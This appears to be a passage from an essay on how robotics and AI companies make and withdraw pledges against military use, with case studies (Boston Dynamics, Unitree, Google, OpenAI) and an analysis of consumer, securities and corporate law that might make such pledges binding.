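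In a deal reported in May 2026, Boston Dynamics planned to sell its Spot robot to a firm that equips police departments, for use with devices including "flash bang" grenades, which stun people with light and noise. The company's ethics committee approved the sale on terms that ruled out protest control and limited the robot to situations such as those with armed suspects or hostages. Employees doubted that the company could control what the police did. After several objected at a company meeting, managers cancelled the deal and said it risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge" (Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*).

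The committee had read the pledge and still approved the sale, so the pledge alone did not decide the outcome. But it gave employees a published commitment to cite against a particular deal, and Google's staff no longer had one in 2026. The sale was also small compared with the company's plans for humanoid robots, so keeping the promise meant giving up fairly little money.

Chinese state television has shown B1 robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company, carrying assault rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodian troops. Unitree said in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, thinks the company "isn't really lying". He says tax breaks, state designations and sales to universities bring civilian firms into China's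 defence system without any direct order.

The third-party defence addresses the charge that Unitree armed its own robots, but it does less to show that Unitree kept its promise to review customers. Sun cites procurement records from December 2022, two months after the pledge, in which North University of China described a Unitree purchase as intended for "weapon science and technology". The university has a long history of weapons work. Unitree may not have seen the records, especially if it sold through a dealer, but a basic check on the buyer would have raised questions.

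The American military has done much the same thing. In September 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 during an exercise, Martina reported for Reuters. A manufacturer cannot easily stop a buyer from attaching a weapon to a robot, just as Meta could not recall Llama from people who had downloaded it.

The Pentagon nevertheless objects to Unitree's ties to the Chinese state. It put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. It withdrew that list without explanation and reissued it in June, so sources give different dates for the listing (The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*).

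Armies that want an armed robot dog do not depend on the signatories. Ghost Robotics, an American non-signatory, has shipped about 1,000 four-legged robots, mostly to military and government customers, though Martina describes their use as surveillance and search. Each sells for more than $165,000, while Unitree's B series costs under $100,000. The pledge may make an armed robot more expensive for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon can still get one.

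### Why a company can withdraw a principle

Unlike a contract, a published principle usually has no second party who can enforce it. Google's managers wrote the 2018 list without promising it to anyone in particular or receiving anything in exchange, so they could delete it without asking anyone. They had also left themselves room to change it by stating "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The people the list protected, such as those a weapon might injure, had no agreement with Google and no right to be consulted.

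In some legal systems, a person who reasonably relies on a promise can enforce it without a contract. An engineer who turned down another job because of Google's principles might try this argument. She would have to show that the company made a definite promise, which would be hard because Google stated in the principles that it was willing to change them.

Withdrawing a published principle can still embarrass a company, because readers can compare the old page with the new one, which is how the OpenAI change came to light. But embarrassment restrains companies only while people are paying attention, and Google had no obvious loss of customers in 2025. A year later, Google (2026) described its revision as reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

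### What might bind a company further

American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive customers, and a company's claims about its ethics can fall under that ban. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident sued Nike over public statements defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, so the state's false-advertising laws could apply. Nike settled the next year and agreed to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. California voters later limited such suits to people who had lost money or property, which would exclude most critics of military AI.

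The Federal Trade Commission, the main national consumer agency, can act without showing such a loss. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information but did. It then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. The case, which Gateway settled, suggests that a company may change a promise for the future but not for what customers have already handed over in reliance on it.

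Neither case would have stopped Google or OpenAI from changing its rules. The law punishes statements that are false when made, so companies have an unfortunate incentive to delete a promise before signing a defence contract, which is much safer than leaving it up. The law would matter more where a company still advertises a limit that its contract does not contain. OpenAI's published red line against directing autonomous weapons, for example, is broader than the contract language it has released. A regulator would still have to show that the difference misled customers and affected their decisions.

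*Securities law* similarly protects investors from false statements, but courts seldom treat ethical commitments as statements of fact. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's code of conduct, and a pension fund sued because HP had promoted that code to investors. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, calling such codes "inherently aspirational". Courts treat specific facts differently. In 2021 the same court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for repeating old risk warnings while it allegedly knew about a privacy flaw in Google+, its social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million. An investor would therefore have a better case against a company that concealed a particular weapons contract than against one that abandoned a principle. Even then, the investor must have lost money,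 and news of a defence contract may well raise the share price.

A *public benefit corporation* is a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's for-profit business became one in October 2025. Four months later OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" terms, and its new status does not seem to have been an obstacle. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, and courts normally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. The stated purposes are also broad enough that directors could argue either that arming a democracy benefits humanity or that refusing to arm it does. No court appears to have decided whether military work breaches an AI company's stated purpose.

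Benefit corporation status is probably more useful to directors who want to keep a limit. Anthropic's board risked billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and if investors had sued, the board could have replied that the law allowed it to consider more than profit. Anthropic also created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. That makes it harder for investors to replace a cautious board, but gives the public no right to sue. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped that form by May 2024.

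*Shareholder votes* are the most direct method, but have achieved little so far. In December 2023 and December 2024, Microsoft's shareholders voted down a proposal that asked only for a report on the risks of its weapons development. Such proposals are usually advisory, so managers could have ignored even a majority. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold special shares that carry most of the votes, so other shareholders could not have restored the 2018 list without at least one of them.

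A company could bind itself more firmly by writing a ban into its charter, which directors cannot amend without a shareholder vote. It could also sign a contract that lets an outside organisation sue if it breaks the ban. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have done either.
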